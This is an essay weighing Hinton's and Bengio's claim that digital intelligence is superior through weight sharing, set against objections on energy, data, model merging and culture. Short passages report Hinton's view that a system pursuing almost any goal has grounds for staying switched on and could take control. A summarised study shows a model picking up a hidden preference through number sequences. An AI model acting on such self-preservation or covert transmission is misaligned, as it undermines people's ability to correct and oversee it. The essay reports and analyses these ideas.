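# Objections to the claim that digital intelligence is inherently superior to human intelligence

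## Hinton and Bengio's argument, step by step

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists whose research led to today's artificial intelligence, argue that digital intelligence has advantages no biological brain can match. Digital intelligence here means a learning system whose program and learned state people can copy exactly and run on any suitable computer. The advantages come from this copying, because thousands of copies can run on different machines and share what each one learns.

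Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, came to this view late. He recalled in a 2026 podcast interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, that he had always believed digital systems would get smarter as engineers made them more like brains, until he saw that they already had something "much better than our brains". In a conversation transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he dates the worry to the beginning of 2023.

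### Neural networks and how they learn

An artificial neural network is a program that imitates the brain's network of nerve cells in simplified form. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the network has learned. Learning strengthens some connections and weakens others (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025).

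Hinton's usual example is a network that detects whether a picture shows a bird. Its input is the brightness of each pixel. One unit might have large positive weights from three pixels in a column and large negative weights from the three pixels to their right. If both columns are equally bright, the inputs cancel and the unit stays off. If the left column is bright and the right one is dim, the unit switches on, which means the network has detected a small piece of edge. The next layer combines edges into shapes that might be a beak or an eye. A further layer detects a beak and an eye in the right positions to make a head, and the last layer adds up the evidence for a bird.

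Nobody could set a billion such weights by hand, so the network starts with random ones. An engineer could change one weight slightly, run a few hundred pictures through the network, keep the change if the answers improved, and move on to the next weight. Hinton tells the political scientist Yascha Mounk in the interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that this would eventually work, but would take billions of years.

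Backpropagation replaces the trials with a calculation. Suppose the network gives a 55 per cent probability of "bird" to a picture of a bird. Working backwards through the layers from the gap between that answer and the right one, the procedure uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, whether a small increase or decrease would narrow the gap. Each weight then moves slightly in that direction, perhaps enough to raise the probability to 55.001 per cent. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn the same way by predicting the next word of a text. The text contains the next word, so no person has to supply the right answers.

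Networks can also share knowledge without copying weights. In distillation, one network learns to imitate another's outputs. It learns more than it would from single answers because the outputs include probabilities for many possible answers. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture Hinton gave at Queen's University in Canada, a language model assigns a probability to each of some 32,000 possible next words or word fragments, and the imitator learns something even from the tiny probabilities. For example, it can learn from them that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

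### What digital hardware buys

Hinton set out the argument most compactly in two lecture abstracts from 2023, one in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), for a talk at Cambridge that May, and the other in his own *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, from November. Both begin with engineers' choice to design digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. This exactness requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets the same program behave identically on physically different machines. A network's weights therefore work the same way on all of them. Hinton calls such a model immortal because, even if every computer running it were destroyed, weights saved on a tape would let it run again as before on new machines built years later.

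A machine that learns has less need of this exactness, because nobody specifies its steps. Its designers could give up the separation of software from hardware and let the learning exploit the physical quirks of one device. Much like a brain, such an analogue device would compute with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, and use very little power. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the learned knowledge dies with the hardware.

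*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that manufacturing leaves small differences between analogue devices. A learning procedure can work around those differences, but the resulting weights then suit only that device. Similarly, a person's connection strengths fit that person's own neurons and would be useless in another brain, so a younger person can acquire an older person's knowledge only by imitating what they say and do. Hinton regards this as distillation under bad conditions, and writes that "education is a slow and painful process".

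### A sentence against a trillion weights

Digital copies have a faster route. Start with *N* copies of one model, all with the same weights *w*, and give each copy different data. Copy number *i* works out the change Δ*wᵢ* that its own data call for. The copies then exchange these changes, and every copy applies the average:

*w*(new) = *w* + (Δ*w₁* + Δ*w₂* + … + Δ*w_N*) / *N*

If a weight is 0.50 in both of two copies, and one copy computes a change of +0.04 while the other computes −0.02, the average change is +0.01 and both copies move to 0.51. Averaging only makes sense if the copies start out identical, and since they are identical again afterward, they can begin another round. At Queen's University, Hinton compared this to a thousand students who each take one course but, by sharing weights as they go, all learn the content of all thousand courses.

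Hinton's figures for the difference vary with the size of the model. A sentence carries about 100 bits, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. In a lecture in Hobart in January 2026, he said that two digital agents averaging their weights share a billion bits, ten million times as much, according to another summary from the same site, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). In a podcast interview that June, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he took a model with a trillion connections and put the exchange at around a trillion bits. That is roughly one bit per connection, and ten billion times as much as a sentence carries. Hinton reckons a human life at about two billion seconds, so someone speaking a sentence every second from birth would need five lifetimes to convey that much.

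These numbers measure the size of the message but not how much of it is new knowledge, which depends on what the copies have learned since their last exchange. In the abstract for his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton nevertheless offers weight sharing as one reason why large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, compares how fast computers and people can share information. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he imagines a sceptic who objects that nobody can prepare for superhuman AI without knowing what it would look like. Bengio replies that digital technology can bring advantages of its own, even if researchers never fully master the principles of human intelligence. Computers on fast connections can exchange trillions of parameters (weights), while people exchange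 a few bits per second through language. Computers can therefore learn from bodies of text, such as the whole internet, that no one could read in a lifetime.

Hinton's case for digital superiority rests largely on the sharing of weights. Bengio credits Hinton for this point but relies on it less. He already thought it quite possible that researchers would soon improve neural networks' deliberate reasoning, and he treats weight sharing as an addition to that.

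### The case for backpropagation

Pooling would help little if each copy learned badly. Hinton's second supporting point is that digital computers can run backpropagation, which in his judgement "scales much better" than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware. Backpropagation depends on the exactness of digital hardware because it needs an accurate account of what every unit did to work out how each weight affected the answer. An analogue device with many unmeasured quirks can't provide that account, so it needs a learning procedure that works without one.

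*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* lends this some support. It finds that many brain-inspired procedures suit analogue hardware well but do not necessarily compete with backpropagation on digital machines. It also suggests that purpose-built hardware could in theory make such procedures much faster and cheaper to run. Hinton's "yet found" describes the state of research and leaves open the possibility of a better analogue method.

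Hinton's claim for digital systems concerns how much they can absorb in total, and he does not claim that backpropagation beats the brain at everything. He acknowledges that nobody knows how the brain works out which connections to strengthen. He also points out that brains and language models face nearly opposite problems. A brain has about 100 trillion connections but only a couple of billion seconds of experience, while a large language model has around one trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. Backpropagation is very good at packing a great deal of experience into few connections, whereas a brain has to learn as much as it can from each event. Hinton told Mounk that the brain may have a more sample-efficient method, meaning one that learns more from each example.

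### Three claims that often travel together

Discussions of the argument tend to run three claims into one:

1. Digital systems acquire and share knowledge better than people do.
2. They will therefore become more intelligent than people overall.
3. They will therefore be dangerous.

Hinton's abstracts are more cautious than many accounts of them. He writes that large-scale digital computing is "probably" far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and that it "may soon" be much more intelligent than people. The phrase "inherently superior" comes from the Stellar Moments summary of the Queen's University lecture.

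Hinton adds a further premise, because better sharing does not by itself produce greater intelligence. Go programs that learned by copying expert moves could never become much better than the experts, and he concedes that language models that learn to predict human writing are in the same position. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, surpassed the experts by playing against itself, which generated new training data. Hinton expects language models to do something similar by reasoning from what they have already learned, finding contradictions and correcting them. This prediction does not depend on the averaging of weights. Without such reasoning, a network that had pooled the contents of every library might be extraordinarily well read but no more intelligent than people. Because he expects models to improve in this way, Hinton thinks AI will overtake people "in the end, at everything",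 though one area at a time, as it already has in chess and Go.

The argument needs another premise to show that such machines would be dangerous. The Cambridge abstract raises the prospect of machines much more intelligent than people but does not mention harm. In the November version Hinton adds that digital intelligences, being immortal and not having evolved, should be less susceptible to religion and wars. He also says that if a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task, "ever wanted to take control", people would probably be unable to stop it. The argument from copying and sharing bears on whether people could stop such a system, not on whether it would want control. Hinton drew this distinction in Toronto in November 2026, when he called being intelligent and wanting what people want "two very different things", as reported by Field (2026)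 in *‘Sock puppets’*. He expects trouble for other reasons, mainly that a system pursuing almost any goal has grounds for staying switched on.

Hinton gives odds of 10 to 20 per cent that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. After Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the figure as unscientific, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

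Bengio builds the separation into his vocabulary. An AI is "superhuman" if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. It is "superdangerous" if it is superhuman and would also threaten humanity were it to have goals with catastrophic results. He invites readers to put their own probabilities on four statements. *A* is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. *B* is that someone then deliberately sets it a catastrophic task, and *C* that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and badly misaligned with human wishes. *D* is that existing defences hold. The risk is then approximately

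*P_A* × [1 − (1 − *P_B*)(1 − *P_C*)] × (1 − *P_D*)

As an illustration, setting every probability to one half gives a result of about 19 per cent. If *B* and *C* are both impossible, the result is zero, however capable the machine is. Bengio also holds that an AI could do catastrophic harm without surpassing people in every ability, since even a virus, which has little or no intelligence, could destroy humanity. Refuting everything Hinton says about weight sharing would not answer this worry.

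Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Some question whether digital machines' demands for energy, data and computing power will allow the promised advantages to appear at all. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár doubts Hinton's claims about backpropagation. Others dispute the comparison between weights and sentences, because averaging weights works only between identical copies and because people also teach, write and build on what earlier generations found. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the inference from absorbing knowledge to general intelligence, and thinks serious progress in reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, expects machines to surpass people eventually but denies that greater intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

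## Energy, data and computing power

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts available to its computers, enough to power 52 million brains. Colossus 2 is second, with about 946 megawatts. At full power, the New Carlisle computers would use as much energy in 12 seconds as a brain uses in 20 years, about 3.5 megawatt-hours. If digital intelligence needs power on this scale, it may never be plentiful enough for its advantages to matter.

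### Is energy a ceiling or a price?

A data centre, however, answers many users at once, so energy per answer is a fairer comparison. In August 2025 Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. A brain also needs a body, and *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) puts a person's whole metabolism at around 100 watts. At that rate, a person uses as much energy as the prompt in 9 seconds. For a question that would take someone five minutes, the machine uses less energy.

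Agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, use more energy. At Google's figure, an agent that called its model a thousand times would use 240 watt-hours, about what a brain uses in a day and a half of office work. The real figure could be much higher, since a step in a long task often involves far more text than a typical chat prompt.

None of this includes the energy used in training. Hinton concedes that digital hardware needs more energy to make exact copying possible, but replies that one training run serves every copy. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt site spent 100 days training a single model. It would use 2.4 million megawatt-hours, as much as 690,000 brains use in 20 years. That would be absurd for one learner, but divided among a million running copies it comes to 2.4 megawatt-hours each, which is less than one brain uses by the age of 20.

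The cost of AI computing is also falling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The report cautions that more advanced systems may need much more computing, which would offset part of the saving.

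Energy would be a ceiling only if superhuman thinking needed more power than anyone could generate. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue exactly that. They estimate the power a superintelligence would need as

*E*(superintelligence) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

Here *E*(brain) is 12 watts, their figure for the power one brain uses, and *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. *G* is the number of people the machine has to outthink, and *s* is the factor by which it has to beat them. They set *s* at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one.

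The result depends almost entirely on *f*, which they take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. They scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain and put the brain's advantage at 9 × 10⁸. (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by the brain's 12 watts gives a quarter of that.) The simulation also needed more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so they multiply by another 30,000 to get 2.7 × 10¹³. Outperforming a single brain threefold would then take about 10¹⁵ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Outperforming all eight billion people would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 46 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

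Stiefel and Coggan's argument is weak because it assumes that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a person's brain. They compare intelligence to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it, but a car does not simulate the ox. The efficiency comparison can also be reversed, because each kind of hardware is very inefficient at imitating the other. Frontier, the supercomputer they cite, performs about 80 billion arithmetic operations per joule. Someone who takes half a minute to multiply two numbers with a 12-watt brain uses 360 joules on one operation. By that measure the computer is about 3 × 10¹³ times more efficient, almost exactly the factor they found in the brain's favour.

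Their figure is also very sensitive to this assumption. They allow that a cruder imitation of the brain might need a thousand times less power, but say that this would not solve the problem. Yet it would bring the estimate for a single brain down to about a trillion watts, slightly below the American capacity they quote. That would still be an enormous amount of power, but the method cannot show that imitating a brain is impossible if one plausible change to its inputs brings the estimate within existing capacity. For now, energy limits how many copies can run and who can afford them, and New Carlisle's capacity is still less than a thousandth of what American power stations can generate.

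### How much each lesson teaches

Hinton's picture of a thousand students pooling what they learn from a thousand courses doesn't specify how much each student learns. In 2023 Huszár objected that 10,000 parallel lessons achieve little if each teaches a model far less than it would teach a person. His example is a rule about word order. Someone who reads, for example, that a language puts its verbs last can apply the rule to the next sentence. A network trained on the same statement mostly becomes a little more likely to produce that statement, and it needs many sentences that follow the rule before it starts following the rule itself. If a lesson teaches a model one ten-thousandth of what it would teach a person, 10,000 copies together learn as much as one person, and less if their lessons overlap.

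Language models can also learn in a way that avoids much of this problem. If the word-order rule is in a model's instructions, the model can usually follow it at once, without any change to its weights. It uses its context, which is the text available to it while it works. Genewein and colleagues call this "a very potent way" to improve a model's abilities, and engineers now rely on it when they give models web search, stored notes and documents to look up.

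What a model learns in this way lasts only as long as the text stays in its context. Copies of the model cannot share it by averaging their weights, because the weights have not changed. One copy can write the lesson down for the others to read. The copies are then sharing knowledge through language, as people do, although a model can read several books in seconds.

To answer Huszár fully, a model would have to turn single experiences into lasting changes in its weights, and keep doing so without losing what it knew before. Researchers call this continual learning. Genewein and colleagues list its absence among the clear practical limitations of today's models, whose weights stay frozen after training. Developers can train the next model on what the current one has written, but the lessons then reach only the next model's weights. Huszár's objection therefore still applies to learning by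 weight changes, the kind Hinton's argument depends on, but it applies much less to what a model can do with a rule it has just read.

Huszár also questions the case for backpropagation. Researchers have failed to find an equally good learning method for analogue hardware, but that does not show that none exists. The brain is a good reason to suspect that one does, since it learns on 20 watts and, as Hinton acknowledges, may learn more from each example. Hinton's wording leaves room for such a method, but the objection still makes backpropagation a poor basis for calling digital systems *inherently* superior, because one discovery could end their lead in learning.

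Such a discovery would not refute the copying argument. Engineers would have to choose between analogue learners that use little energy but cannot share weights and digital ones that use a lot of energy but can. Genewein and colleagues mention analogue computing and brain-like chips among the changes that might follow if progress with present methods stalls.

### Bytes and words

The claim that people learn from less has a rival, and it comes from another critic of language models. LeCun argues that children learn from an enormous amount of data, most of it visual. In Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he starts from the roughly 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has spent awake. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and he allows each fibre one byte a second, which makes 2 megabytes a second for the two eyes:

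16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much as all the text on the internet, which would take a person around 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

This calculation has changed in two years. In slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) assumed ten bytes a second per optic nerve fibre and a text corpus of 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child received 50 times as much data. He has since cut the rate for the nerve tenfold and raised his figure for text fivefold, which makes the two totals about equal. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checks the earlier version, cites an estimate of the nerve's capacity close to his new one. It adds that the real information content is probably lower by orders of magnitude. One moment of vision is much like the next,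 so a count of raw bytes overstates how much there is to learn. People born blind, who get none of this input, also grow up to speak and reason as well as anyone.

Measured in words, however, children learn language from far less data than language models do. BabyLM, a research competition held since 2023 to train language models on as much language as a child gets, compares children with Chinchilla, an older model. Chinchilla saw 1.4 trillion words in training, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, BabyLM entrants usually train on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter track, and compete on tests of grammar. Liu, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), who summarise the third round, describe the aim as still being to close the gap in data efficiency between human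 and machine learners. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the fourth round, keeps the human-sized word limit and adds a track for several languages.

LeCun's slides count two bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), so 100 million words come to about 270 megabytes. The optic nerves carry that much in a little over two minutes. A child therefore learns from far fewer words than a large language model but takes in about as much data, measured in bytes.

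A critic who wants to use both facts has to explain how they fit together. Children may need so few words because they have already learned from sight and touch what the words refer to. In that case the brain may have better data but no better learning method, and engineers could close the gap by training machines on video and robot experience. Digital systems would then be well placed, since they could record far more of this experience than any child has and use it to train any number of models. Alternatively, the brain may extract more from each example, as Huszár's objection suggests, in which case more video would not close the gap.

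Evolution complicates both readings, because a newborn inherits the results of natural selection. Lloyd and Reilly describe the whole history of natural selection as the training set behind natural intelligence, and estimate that life has performed 10⁵⁰ to 10⁵² elementary chemical operations. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so a child can inherit very little of that history as stored knowledge. A child more likely inherits a good way of learning, which fits the second reading better than the first.

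LeCun's data calculation is aimed at language models, so it does not refute Hinton's general claim about digital intelligence. LeCun thinks that text alone will not produce an understanding of the physical world, and he is building "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen next and what their actions would change. These systems are also digital, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he says there is "no question" that machines will one day match humans in all domains.

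### Whether data and computing power will run out

Even a wasteful learner can get far if its supply keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Chips deliver about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computing for the same result:

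1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

One estimate, rounded down, is that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If that lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold, and each AI system running today could be replaced by more copies than there are people.

The hardware part of the estimate, in which chips and investment together give 3.75-fold growth a year, roughly fits what is being built. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is slightly more than tripling each year. Investment is the factor most likely to slow, because spending cannot grow 2.5-fold every year for long unless AI earns enough to pay for it. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth a year. More computing also need not bring proportionally more ability. Genewein and colleagues leave open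 whether tenfold growth in computing will bring steady or accelerating gains in ability.

They list seven frictions that could slow progress. One is scarcity of money, energy and materials. Another is that research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Copying would help directly with this problem, because training 18 times as many scientists takes years, while a company with a capable artificial researcher could run 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work.

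Data is the more serious constraint. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can generate more text, but naively training them on their own output makes them stagnate or even get worse. A better method is to have a model make many attempts at a problem, keep the ones that succeed, and train on those. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used a version of this method to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. The method requires a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

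Mathematical results from 2026 show how far AI can go beyond existing human text. *From AGI to ASI* cites, among other examples, an AI proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. It also cites a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify line by line. OpenAI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean. The models could not have copied these proofs, because no one had written them before. They are the best evidence so far for Hinton's prediction that language models will get beyond human writing by reasoning, and they count heavily against the view that a shortage of human text sets a general limit.

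In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026) gives his explanation from the same visit, that predicting the next word works well where sequences are predictable, as in code and mathematics, but most of the real world is much less predictable. He points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere.

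Predictability is probably only part of the reason. LeCun himself notes in his conversation with Manyika that a system can rate its own work by running a program or checking a proof, whereas most other answers need a human judge. The exception could therefore extend to any field where someone builds a reliable test that is easy to run. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of such tests for general ability the "evaluation problem" and consider it unsolved.

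They also describe the "abstraction barrier", their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that today's models, which learn from concepts people have already formed, may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. In a thought experiment, they find it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as now, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. The proofs of 2026 do not settle this, since a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts. And a model that did invent a new concept in physics or biology would still have to test it against the world. More copies of the model could run more experiments in parallel, but a chemical reaction would take just as long.

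## Copying weights compared with human teaching and culture

Hinton estimates that two copies of a large model exchange ten billion times as many bits as a spoken sentence contains. Only models whose weights correspond one to one can share knowledge this way, and most of the bits they exchange carry no new information.

### Why the copies must match

Two networks can compute exactly the same thing and still produce nonsense when someone averages their weights. Take a network with one input, *x*, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Engineers call this operation relu. In network A the hidden weights are 1 and −1, and the output weights are also 1 and −1, so A computes

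relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*) = *x*

Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, and it computes the same function.

| Network | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output when *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The averaged network returns zero for every input. If an engineer swaps B's units back before averaging, the result is simply A again.

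Larger networks have far more possible orderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ ways to reorder the units of one common image-recognition network without changing what it computes. Networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with the same ordering. Copies of one model avoid this problem because each unit does the same job in every copy. They can also learn separately for a while. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained two copies from a shared starting point on data in different orders (reviewed in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, 2026). The average of the two copies still worked well if they separated after the earliest part of training.

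Researchers have tried to extend averaging to models that did not start out identical, by aligning them first. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's as closely as possible; the fastest takes seconds. They used these algorithms to merge two separately trained image classifiers without increasing error. When the two networks had learned from different data, the merged network had a lower average error score than either original, but it did not classify more images correctly. They also constructed networks that no reordering can align.

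Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the method to language models. They measured how much worse a blend of two models predicts text than the originals do on average, at the worst mixing ratio. For two Pythia models with a billion weights each, the gap was 4.60 without alignment. The scale is logarithmic, so this means the blend typically gives the correct next word about a hundredth of the probability the originals give it. Alignment reduced the gap to 0.23, or about four fifths of the original probability. The gap stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another model of similar size. The method also requires that the models have compatible designs and divide text into tokens in the same way.

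A small gap shows that the merged network performs nearly as well as the originals, but it doesn't show that the merged network kept everything both of them had learned. Merging many models is even harder than merging two. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that an earlier method aligns each network with the average of all the others, which may be a bad network, and proposes merging in pairs instead. For now, copies of one model can pool what they learn in the way Hinton describes, but models from rival companies have to learn from each other's outputs.

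Learning from another model's outputs can also depend on the two models sharing a base model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers alone. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of its answers, up from 12 per cent before the training. When the two models had different base models, the second generally did not acquire the preference.

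Subliminal learning is too unreliable to be a good way of passing on knowledge. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared in smaller public models when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on to them. The effect also depended on the standing instructions in the model's context. In one test, a trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9 per cent when given none. Nief and colleagues could not check the OpenAI models in which Cloud's group saw strong effects, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains them.

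### Bits sent and lessons learned

When identical copies of a model average their changes, the result is the same as if one copy had processed all their examples together. Engineers train large models this way, spreading the examples over many chips. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which an image network took 29 hours to train on 8 chips and one hour on 256, with the same accuracy. Training was 29 times faster with 32 times as many chips, so at that scale it sped up almost in proportion to the number of chips.

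At larger scales the benefit runs out. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with two quantities, the number of updates a model needs to reach a given level of performance (steps) and the number of examples it has to process:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + *B_c* / *B*)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + *B* / *B_c*)

*B* is the number of examples used for each update, and *B_c* is a threshold called the critical batch size. When *B* equals *B_c*, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. When *B* is ten times *B_c*, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum examples. Increasing the number of copies tenfold again would reduce the steps by only about 8 per cent but raise the examples to 101 times the minimum.

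The weight change computed from one example is partly right for the whole body of data and partly noise specific to that example. Averaging over many examples cancels the noise. After that, another thousand copies will compute almost exactly the same change as the first thousand, so they add little.

Later measurements also find a threshold, but of a different size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training language models with one billion and seven billion weights from saved checkpoints. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens per update. McCandlish and colleagues' shortcut for estimating it, based on how much gradients vary between examples, gave results several orders of magnitude too low. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*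 (2026) finds that the useful batch size grows with the amount of training data but hardly at all with the size of the model.

The limit also depends on the task. Li and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. On competition mathematics, they could raise the number of problems per update from 64 to 1,024 without reducing how much the model learned from each attempt, provided they also adjusted the size of the updates. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems, the model learned less from each attempt. McCandlish and colleagues reported that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 could use more than a million moments of play per update, while image recognition systems could use only tens of thousands of pictures. Adding copies can keep helping up to a higher number when experience is noisy and it is hard to tell what caused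 a success.

The size of the messages is therefore a poor measure of learning. Suppose a copy with a trillion weights reads a document of 4,096 tokens and sends the other copies its change to every weight. With 32,000 possible tokens, each takes about 15 bits to specify, so the whole document fits into about 61,000 bits. The change follows entirely from the document and from weights the other copies already have, so it can't give them any information about the world that they couldn't get from the document. By that measure, a trillion-bit message contains at most about 61,000 bits of new information, equivalent to about 600 sentences at Hinton's figure of 100 bits each.

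Weight sharing still saves the other copies the effort of studying the document, which is an advantage over people, who have to read a textbook after they receive it. But this saved effort is a much smaller advantage than Hinton's ratio suggests.

Averaging also dilutes unusual lessons. If one copy in a thousand encounters a fact that would change some weight by +0.04, and the other copies have no change to make to that weight, the average change is +0.00004. Adding the changes instead would preserve the rare lesson, but would also multiply any change the copies all share by a thousand. Hinton's thousand students can learn all thousand courses through averaging, as language models learn many subjects at once, but one student's single remarkable experience barely changes the weights.

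### What copies share once they are in use

Most copies of a chatbot run with fixed weights while they serve the public, so they can share what they discover only through text, as a human team does. But some developers now retrain their models very often. According to Daily Dose of DS, the company behind the code editor Cursor described a system in March 2026 that turns users' interactions with its coding model into a training signal and produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. What some users teach the model in the morning can therefore affect its answers to all users by evening. The company gathers the experience centrally and replaces the running copies instead of averaging their weights, but the effect is close to what Hinton describes. This method depends on a steady supply of users whose reactions show whether an answer was good.

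Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power: faster input and output, faster thinking, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact replication, and rapid sharing of experience. They add that only similar instances can share experience by exchanging averaged weight changes. They also note that any system can replay another's recorded experience, but watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to act.

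Suppose the recordings show a player who has been told which of two boxes holds a prize, so every box the player opens contains it. A model that learns only from the recordings may learn to expect the prize in whichever box it opens, and then choose at random with complete confidence. More recordings would not help, because they would also leave out what the player knew.

Objections to weight averaging do not apply to exact replication, which does not need the same conditions. Even if no copy learned anything after release, the ability to make many copies of a trained expert within hours would be a large advantage over human education.

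Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at the French research institute Inria, rejects Hinton's argument. As Jordan describes it, Hinton believes that researchers understand how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and will get exponential growth and then superintelligence by combining what the copies learn. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an October interview for the newspaper *Libération*.

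Jordan gives little argument for this verdict in the interview, and his summary gets Hinton partly wrong. Hinton says that nobody knows how the brain decides which connections to strengthen, and he bases his case on how digital computers differ from brains. Every day, engineers also copy models and combine what the copies learn. Jordan would have a better case against the exponential growth, because the measurements of batch size show diminishing returns from adding copies, but he does not make that argument.

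### One person or a whole culture

Hinton says that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Researchers who study culture object that human intelligence is not found mainly in individuals. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that inventions come from networks of people who learn from one another, recombine existing ideas and sometimes get lucky. They say that how fast a society innovates depends on how many people are in contact, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how much they differ. A genius without that network would have to start almost from nothing. If they are right, the fair comparison for an AI system is with cumulative culture, including libraries, laboratories and apprenticeships.

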